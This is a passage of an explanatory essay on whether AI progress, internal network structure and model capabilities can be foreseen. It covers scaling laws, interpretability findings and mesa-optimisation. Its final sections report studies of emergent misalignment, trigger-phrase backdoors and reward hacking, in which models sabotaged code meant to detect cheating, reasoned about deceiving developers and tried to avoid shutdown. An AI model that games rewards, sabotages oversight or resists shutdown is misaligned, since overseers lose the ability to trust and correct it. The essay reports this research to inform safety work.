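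Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from a newsletter on AI research, makes the opposite forecast. It expects models to become central to building their successors, but it also expects friction to build up. The more computation and agents (AI systems that act on their own) a company puts into a problem, the more work it loses or repeats. Progress would then be closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. The economic models include some of this friction, since *r* falls when parallel work is wasteful. The two sides disagree about how much friction there will be.

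### Progress up to autumn 2026

The broadest record of AI progress so far is close to a straight line. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. The highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. The new training method therefore more than doubled the rate of progress but did not produce one enormous jump. This is roughly what Byrnes's critics expect from a new method.

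The individual steps were modest too. The reasoning model o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and the larger o1 scored about 143 that December, a gain of about five months' progress in three months. A two-year discontinuity would be a gain of 28 points in one release, equal to the total rise in the two years since reasoning models appeared.

No developer has kept the lead permanently either. The top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model, but its rivals caught up. These figures are the best evidence against a very large jump from the methods companies now use. They cannot rule out a jump from a method that nobody has tried at scale, and they include only models that outsiders could test.

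Whether a trend contains a jump can also depend on the scale. One of the measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch uses the logarithm of this length, so a rise from one hour to two counts the same as a rise from eight to sixteen. On an ordinary scale, steady doubling always seems to have taken off recently. The logarithm is therefore the right choice for detecting a change in the trend, but it may be wrong for judging danger if the step from eight hours to sixteen is the one that lets a model work unsupervised overnight.

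There is also some direct evidence on the feedback loop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safety. In it, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This counts against a loop already running at full strength, but it doesn't rule out smaller speed-ups, and the company was judging its own work.

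The most dramatic result of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test launched in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. The rise took at least two steps, by different companies, and both were very large for a single model.

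On broader measures, the same model was hardly ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index and scored 6 points above OpenAI's previous model. A broad average can hide a sharp rise in one skill, especially if few of the tests depend on that skill. This would matter a great deal if the skill were the last one an AI needed to do dangerous work unaided.

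Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to connect models to the puzzles. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with other software, which included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes. The model was the same, so training can't explain the 37-point difference. A developer that tests a new model with only one set of tools may badly underestimate its capability.

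## What structure forms inside a network that nobody designed?

The second premise, that the system's internal structure is emergent, is true almost by definition if engineers train the system end to end. The argument depends more on what kind of structure training produces. If training tended to build the modules an engineer would have built, people could still test them one at a time, and the premise would be harmless.

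### One score, many solutions

The network with one parameter *w* had a single right answer, *w* = 3. Suppose it has two parameters instead, and outputs *u* × *v* times its input. Every pair whose product is 3 gives a loss of zero, including 1 and 3, 6 and 0.5, and −1 and −3. If both parameters start at 1, gradient descent raises them together until each is about 1.73, but if both start at −1, they end at about −1.73. Since both solutions have the same loss, which one training reaches depends only on the starting point.

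These solutions agree on every input, but in a large network two solutions can score equally well in training and behave differently on other inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may give identical outputs even though one relies on features that hold generally and the other on brittle shortcuts. The network that adds handwritten digits, for example, might use some quirk of the photographs that happens to correlate with the right total, and testing it on new photographs with the same quirk would not reveal the difference.

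### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The obvious way to find out what a network has learned is to see which inputs make each neuron's value large. This sometimes works. About a decade ago, researchers found neurons in image networks that detected edges, and neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks or line length. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, parts of a language model responded to both the September 11 attacks and Bible verses.

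The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, a network with two neurons can store three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows at 120 degrees to each other, with the coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's coordinates and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes the error. If A and B are present together, each gives 0.5 instead of 1. But if each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two of them appear together in only about three inputs out of ten thousand. The network can therefore store a third concept with few errors,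 but its first neuron then changes with all three concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can come to represent several concepts even when the network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Superposition is also not inevitable, since developers can train networks under constraints that discourage it.

To separate the mixed concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's values as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. These lists now have millions of entries, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. It is less certain that the entries are the network's own parts. When Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a language model from different random starting points, only about 30% of the entries matched, which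 is a reason to suspect that the method partly determines which entries appear.

### Induction heads

Researchers have had more success identifying particular mechanisms than compiling complete lists of a network's parts. One of the best-known mechanisms is in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, which take information from earlier positions in a text and add it to the current one. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with only two layers of attention heads, trained to predict the next token. They found that two kinds of head worked together to continue repeated patterns.

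Suppose a text mentions "Maria Kowalska" and later contains "Maria" again. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at the position of "Kowalska", that the previous word was "Maria". When the network reaches the second "Maria", an induction head in the next layer matches it to that record and raises the probability of "Kowalska" as the next word. The rule doesn't depend on the particular name, so it works even for a surname that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

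A follow-up in 2022 by Olsson and colleagues covered more than thirty transformers of various sizes. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much the earlier text improves its predictions. In models with at least two layers, this gain rose abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such rise. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the rise appeared in one-layer models too. They also disabled heads one at a time, and in small models disabling the induction heads removed most of the gain.

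This is strong evidence for the small models, because the researchers could both predict when the ability would appear and remove it. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two things happened together. Later work suggests that induction in large models is part of broader circuits (sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour) spread over several layers. Induction still seems to work by looking up an earlier match and copying what followed, but not through a simple pair of heads.

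### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of a trained network is of a very small one. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. It became nearly perfect on the unseen pairs after thousands more passes through the training data.

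The researchers found that it had learned to do addition by rotation. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *ωa*, where *ω* is a whole multiple of 360/113 degrees. It then combines the two numbers using the school identity

cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*),

with a matching one for the sine. Each possible answer *c* gets a score of cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct. With the smallest angle alone, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close for comfort. The network therefore used five angles, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the smallest one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. No one had suggested trigonometry to the network.

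Nanda and colleagues checked this and found that the numbers inside the network varied as waves with the expected periods, and that the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five waves from the output ruined the network's performance, but removing everything else did no harm.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could go back through the checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and measure how much the network relied on it at each stage. The reliance grew steadily from about the 1,400th pass through the data to the 9,400th, while performance on the test pairs stayed poor. Test performance jumped only in the next few thousand passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. The jump was the last stage of a gradual change, which the researchers could see only because they had already taken the finished network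 apart and knew which waves to look for.

The explanation was also less general than it looked. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the starting values can produce a network that averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles, and that some networks run several procedures side by side. Even on a task that fits into one line of code, an engineer cannot tell from near-perfect performance which algorithm the network is using.

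### Is the structure modular?

An induction head is somewhat like a module because a person can describe its function. An engineer's module also has a defined interface, so its internals affect the rest of the system only through known channels. Researchers usually measure whether a network's neurons form groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them, which is a weaker property than having defined interfaces.

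One such measure adds up, over all groups, the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside it. If there are two groups and 10% of each one's connection strength leads outside, the total is 0.2. If the connections are placed without regard to the groups, about half leads outside and the total is about 1. Filan and colleagues (2021) used this measure and found that trained networks typically cluster more than untrained ones. Trained networks often also cluster more than networks with the same connection strengths randomly rearranged, so the clustering depends on where training put the strong connections, not just how many there are. The effect was clearest in small image networks after the researchers had removed weak connections.

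Simulated evolution gives a cleaner comparison. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on both halves of an artificial retina. They measured modularity with a score *Q*, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Networks selected for performance alone reached a *Q* of 0.18, compared with 0.42 when selection also penalised connections. Selection for performance alone put little pressure on these networks to become modular, even though the task divides into a left half and a right half. Gradient descent differs from evolution, but it also optimises only for what its training objective measures.

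Groups of neurons can also form without matching the functions a person would assign to them. Csordás and colleagues (2021) found the connections each function needs by training masks that switch off as many connections as possible while preserving that function. Ordinary networks often had separate connections for different functions, but they failed to reuse a function's connections when it was needed twice. A network that had to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice. A programmer would write one adder and use it for both pairs, so a tester could check it once.

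### A shared workspace

The evidence on large models is newer and mostly comes from the companies that build them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in the model's internal values that correspond to words it is in a position to output. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in its values would alter the final layer, at the current token and all later ones. Averaging the result over a thousand texts gave them a direction for every token in the vocabulary. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal values.

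That small share has a large effect on the model's output. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active as it works out the answer, although the word isn't in the text. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On fifty such two-step questions, swapping produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping also changed the model's plans. After a first line ending in "night", the model was going to finish a couplet with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made it write "morning light", so the intended rhyme had already influenced the word before it.

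Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a global workspace, the neuroscience idea that many specialised processes read from and write to one shared store. Engineers would most welcome this kind of emergent structure, because a shared store is a sort of interface. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", that one change altered the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider set of 192 trials, such replacements worked in only 76, or 101 at double strength. They mostly failed where the original concept had only weakly entered the workspace.

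Much of the model's work also bypasses the workspace. Given a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, it broke lines of text at the right width, although the number for that width appeared in the workspace only when someone asked for it. Suppressing the workspace reduced performance on two-step reasoning nearly to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary of the study lists fluent speech, simple recall and grammar among the things that do not involve the workspace.

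The study offers no evidence of clearly separated modules with specific functions outside the common area. Its method covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Claude therefore seems to have a partly readable common area and, around it, a much larger region whose layout is unknown.

### How much can researchers explain?

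Nobody has a figure for the share of a frontier model's behaviour that current methods explain. The closest number in the review by Barez and colleagues is that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the one behaviour researchers chose to study, but they give no source for this. The range also cannot be extended to a whole model, because researchers tend to study behaviours for which they expect to find a circuit.

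In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on those prompts they saw only part of the computation. Methods have improved since, as the workspace study shows, but most methods for finding circuits still explain how a model produces a single token. An AI agent working on a task for hours produces many tokens, and its behaviour depends on how they fit together.

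Researchers check a proposed circuit mainly by interfering with it. If a model answers 90% of certain questions correctly and disabling the circuit reduces this to 27%, the model has lost 70% of its performance, which measures how necessary the circuit is. If the researchers instead disable everything else and the circuit alone gets 63% right, the circuit is sufficient for 70% of the original performance. They should also disable random sets of components of the same size, since damage anywhere might lower the score.

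Both tests can mislead. Networks often contain several routes to the same answer, and when researchers disable one, others may take over. Performance then drops only slightly, even though the model normally relies on the disabled route. Barez and colleagues also complain that published work tends to show carefully selected examples without comparing against simple methods, and that people can accept an explanation because it is persuasive, even when it doesn't match what the model does. A stricter check is to use the explanation to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. The explanation of modular addition would pass this check easily, but few explanations of large models come close to passing.

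### Search and goals inside a network

Safety researchers worry most about a structure that would pursue a goal. Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches through parameter settings for one with a low loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the network that gradient descent finds is also an optimiser, one that searches through possible actions and picks those that do best by its own objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser.

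Training might favour such a network because search is compact. A program that must get out of thousands of mazes could store a rule for each one, or a single path-finding procedure that would also handle new mazes. But the training score may not determine what the network searches for. Suppose every maze in training has a green door at the exit. A network that searches for the exit and one that searches for green doors take the same steps and get the same score, and the difference appears only when someone puts a green door somewhere else. This is the earlier point about *u* and *v*, applied to goals.

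Part of this has held up well. Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined a chess network that chooses its moves without any outside search program. In positions with one clearly best continuation, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the information about future moves made it play worse. Bush and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a full search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Although nobody programmed it to plan, it forms plans internally, extends them from both ends, and acts differently when researchers alter them. In language models, the rhyme experiment shows planning over a few words, which is much more limited than a general search over courses of action.

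The evidence that a network forms an objective of its own is weaker. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It behaved as if its goal were to reach the end, but habits such as "jump over obstacles and keep going right" would produce the same behaviour without any represented goal. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the workspace of a model disposed to write malicious code. Its trainers had instilled that disposition, though it is encouraging that the method detected it. It is still unknown whether ordinary training produces a lasting objective that nobody intended, and whether such an objective would show up in the same way.

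Today's language models may also need less hidden search than Hubinger and colleagues expected, because developers train them to reason in writing. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, performance on school mathematics problems fell much less for a model that wrote out its steps than for one that had to answer directly. Writing seems to replace some of the reasoning that would otherwise happen inside the model. People can read the written steps, though a model can still reason about things it does not write down.

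### Ninety per cent of the volume

One could object that these discoveries show trained networks can be understood. Researchers have found copying rules, trigonometry, plans and a shared store of concepts in systems that nobody designed, and in each case changing the mechanism had the effect they expected. A few years ago it was reasonable to doubt that networks contained anything so orderly, but the claim that they are an undifferentiated mass of numbers is now hard to defend.

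Hanson gave a reason for caution in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He was discussing brains and ordinary software, but the point applies fairly well to neural networks. A program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its running time on just 100 of them. A brain computes in parallel, so the functions that run most often would fill most of its volume. A scientist could then understand 90% of the volume as one simple structure and still "hardly understand anything about this total algorithm", because the rest consists of many small parts that seldom run but are still needed.

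The workspace result complicates the analogy, because there a small part of the model's internal activity is both legible and important. A part's size is evidently a poor guide to its importance. Hanson's rarely used lines still have a counterpart in the circuits. Barez and colleagues mention that the components researchers leave out of a circuit, because they contribute little on average, may be the ones that handle edge cases. An account that covers 80% of a behaviour could therefore miss what the model does in an unusual situation, and a safety engineer can't assume that the other 20% is noise.

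## Can developers foresee what a training run will produce?

Before a large training run, developers usually forecast the loss the finished model will reach, and the forecast is often close. The third premise, that nobody can foresee the system's properties well before the run, is therefore wrong about at least one property. But a language model's loss is only its average error in predicting text, and safety engineers need to know what the finished system will be able to do and how it will tend to behave.

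### Forecasting the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to their final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the network's limited size, however well it is trained. The term with *D* is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents by fitting the formula to completed runs.

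Suppose the fit gives *E* = 1.8 and exponents of 0.35, and a particular model's other two terms are 0.2 each, for a loss of 2.2. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, each of the two terms shrinks by a factor of 10^0.35, or about 2.2, to 0.09, and the loss falls to 1.98. The larger run needs about a hundred times the computation, but a team can fit the constants on small runs and calculate the expected loss before starting the larger one.

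Hoffmann and colleagues argued from their results that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, was much too large for the computation used to train it, and that the best size was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on more text with the same computation, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

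These forecasts are less secure than a smooth curve suggests. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that the published constants fit the original data poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, showed that the formula describes those runs well when fitted to all of them. Its predictions for high-compute runs got noticeably worse when they fitted it only to low-compute runs, with a fifty-fold gap in computation between the two groups. Their own method treats training as a noisy descent on a bowl-shaped surface and predicted losses well at up to a thousand times the computation of the runs it was fitted to. But their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of Gopher's computation, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

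Even a perfect forecast of loss would not refute most of the third premise. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2.2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%, and a loss of 1.98 to about 14%. It is hard to infer from these probabilities whether the model can plan a burglary.

The average also hides changes in rare skills. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.004, but the model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from under 1% to 37%, roughly the difference between lacking the skill and having it.

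Chinchilla is an example of how loosely a model's loss is connected to its performance on particular tasks. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model to score about 57% in mid-2022 and 63% a year later. Their forecast was too low even though the effect of more computation on loss was well known by then. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects.

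### Ten correct steps in a row

The dispute over emergent abilities began with results like those in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3, for example, had almost no success at three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. Because the small models' scores were flat, anyone who extrapolated from them would have predicted that the large model would fail too.

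Even the people who know a model best can find it hard to foresee what more scale will achieve. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, in which the model predicts each token only from earlier ones, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. That explanation was sensible, but Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with 540 billion parameters and no such change.

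The model size at which an ability appears can also change. In one study, training models to follow instructions hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and improved it only in models with around 100 billion. Another team soon got the same ability from smaller models with a different architecture.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task needs ten correct steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

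| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Scores rise steadily through the whole table if each correct step counts, but if only a perfect answer earns credit, they stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly. A small test can also miss an ability. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of solving none of the problems on a 100-problem test, and it would then look wholly incapable.

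Schaeffer and colleagues tested both points on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. When they used more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced emergence deliberately in image networks that had improved smoothly. When they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of pictures correctly, the networks' scores rose sharply.

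A sharp curve is therefore poor evidence of a sharp change in the model, but sharp changes may still occur. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out real emergent abilities, and they acknowledge that mistakes are not independent. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on tasks where the model only has to pick one answer. Du and colleagues made a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested models on exams such as MMLU throughout training and measured the probability of the right answer, which can change by any amount. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then rose.

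If such thresholds in loss are reliable, they help forecasters, since developers can predict when a run will reach a given loss. But nobody knows where a threshold is until someone has trained a model past it.

For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one, because an AI that completes nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack may do little damage. The smooth curve underlying that score is useful to forecasters who know which steps the task requires and can test them separately. Even then, small errors in the forecast for each step compound over the whole task. If the forecast success rate is 90% per step and the true rate could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

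### Predicting test scores

Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on particular tests, usually by fitting a curve that relates loss to score on small models and extending it to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

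The curves were also sensitive to seemingly minor choices. On one question-answering test, which of two training datasets appeared better depended on the text researchers used to measure the loss. On another test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues reused data on fairly small models from two existing projects. They think better techniques may overcome some of these problems.

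*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) analyses one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10% gets the question right. A better model might give the right answer 30% but the wrong one 35%, and so get the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the loss on the correct text contains little information about them.

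The best recent methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast the scores of other networks. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. However, it uses the scores a model has achieved so far in training, so it forecasts the rest of a run already under way. An average error of two points, though small for an exam, is large for a dangerous ability, because a developer may want to know about a rise from 0% to 2%.

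Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The predictions were worse for tasks on which the large model's score fluctuated across its last few checkpoints. If a score varies by several points from one day of training to the next, a forecast made months earlier can't reliably be more accurate than that.

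Most of these studies concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then put the model through post-training, which includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from the finding that models pretrained with similar amounts of computation can have very different abilities after post-training. It estimates the highest level that models with a given amount of pretraining reach, rather than a single predicted score. This ceiling is more useful than an average for cautious planning, although a new post-training method could raise it.

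Developers can also look slightly ahead for abilities that have not appeared yet. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, meaning they trained the finished models a little further on examples of it, and the ability to do the task appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would have. By measuring how far different amounts of fine-tuning shifted the point at which the ability appeared, they could predict whether it would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. If the computation used in the largest runs doubles every six months, as it roughly did in the 2010s, this method gives a year's notice. That would be quite valuable to a safety team that already knew which task to fine-tune on.

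### Abilities that nobody trained for

All of these methods extrapolate scores on a test, so they only cover abilities that someone has thought to test. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) distinguishes predicting whether a given model will have a given ability from predicting every ability such models could ever develop. The second is harder because training produces abilities indirectly. For example, predicting what a character in a story will say next is easier if the model can work out what the character wants and which events the character knows about, so training can produce both skills even if neither is part of the training objective.

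Nolfi suggests that the set of abilities a language model can acquire is nevertheless bounded. People wrote the training text, so the abilities needed to understand it should be ones that people have. This would rule out abilities unknown to humans, but not superhuman skill at familiar ones, and he doesn't think it removes the safety problem. He also contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which learned by trial and error without human examples to limit it. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning in post-training, so his bound probably applies less well to current models than to those he wrote about.

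The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model was so effective at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. In its technical assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one experiment, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

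On the company's account, then, the abilities were a by-product, but they were closely related to what it was training for. Anthropic was deliberately making the model better at programming, and someone who can find and repair a flaw knows most of what is needed to exploit it. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that some training tasks exercised related skills. A well-informed observer could have predicted that the next model would be better at this, but predicting how much better would have been far harder. The two earlier successes were a clue, but a test with only a few dozen attempts would probably have recorded no successes.

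### Insecure code and bad character

Developers also need to foresee dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do several things. No formula predicts these in the way that one predicts loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains why even a perfectly stated objective would not guarantee that a model learns to pursue it. A network of limited size can only approximate the ideal solution, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. The data are also only a sample of the situations that the model will meet, so it may learn a shortcut, like the maze network that looks for green doors.

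Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance at what point the errors become dangerous. Their premises don't quite support that conclusion, because they show only that the error is above zero, which is also true of harmless systems such as spam filters, and include no estimate of its size. The case for worrying about dispositions rests more on experiments, and two from 2025 are especially relevant.

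Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

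Models fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. The flawed code alone was evidently not enough; the model generalised from giving answers that amounted to harming an unsuspecting user. In another variant, the fine-tuning data contained flaws only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on unrelated questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

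Perhaps the most telling evidence for the third premise is that experts did not expect emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replicated the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and mention that experts surveyed before the original publication found the result highly unexpected. They produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

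Researchers at OpenAI have found a partial explanation. They identified directions inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened one associated with toxic speech. Weakening that direction reduced the misbehaviour, and so did further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. On this account, the model has learned from human writing what sort of character gives treacherous advice, and gradient descent can strengthen that whole character more easily than it can teach one isolated bad habit. Follow-up work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues supports this. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other topics, and the general solution fitted the data more efficiently.

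An explanation of this kind makes forecasts possible. According to Barez and colleagues, the strength of such character directions predicts whether a fine-tuned model will be broadly misaligned, and some signals available before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the result will be. The failure that surprised experts in early 2025 may therefore have been foreseeable in principle, but nobody foresaw it, and the forecasting methods came only after somebody had found the effect by accident.

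Even a disposition that researchers know about can be too rare to see in tests. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of catching it, but a model that answers ten million requests a day will do it about ten times a day. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of harmful output for each request in a small sample and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with sample size. This let them project the risk for a thousand times as many requests, provided that the requests in use resembled those in the sample.

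### When cheating spreads

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers deliberately chose bad data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) starts from reward hacking, a fault that occurs in ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may end the test process early with a signal that reports success.

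The researchers took a pretrained model and gave it information about such tricks, in most versions by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew the tricks would work on. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, its scores on tests for very different kinds of misconduct also rose, although the training had not rewarded that misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. About half of its answers to a simple question about its goals included reasoning about deceiving its developers.

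The experiment was less natural than its title implies, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks with known weaknesses. But the generalisation had also appeared a few months earlier, when Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The model then produced fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Some of these researchers had also worked on the insecure-code study, so their result is not fully independent confirmation.

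MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect. It did not occur when they stopped the model from cheating, and training on a wider variety of safety examples helped. They also tried what they call inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

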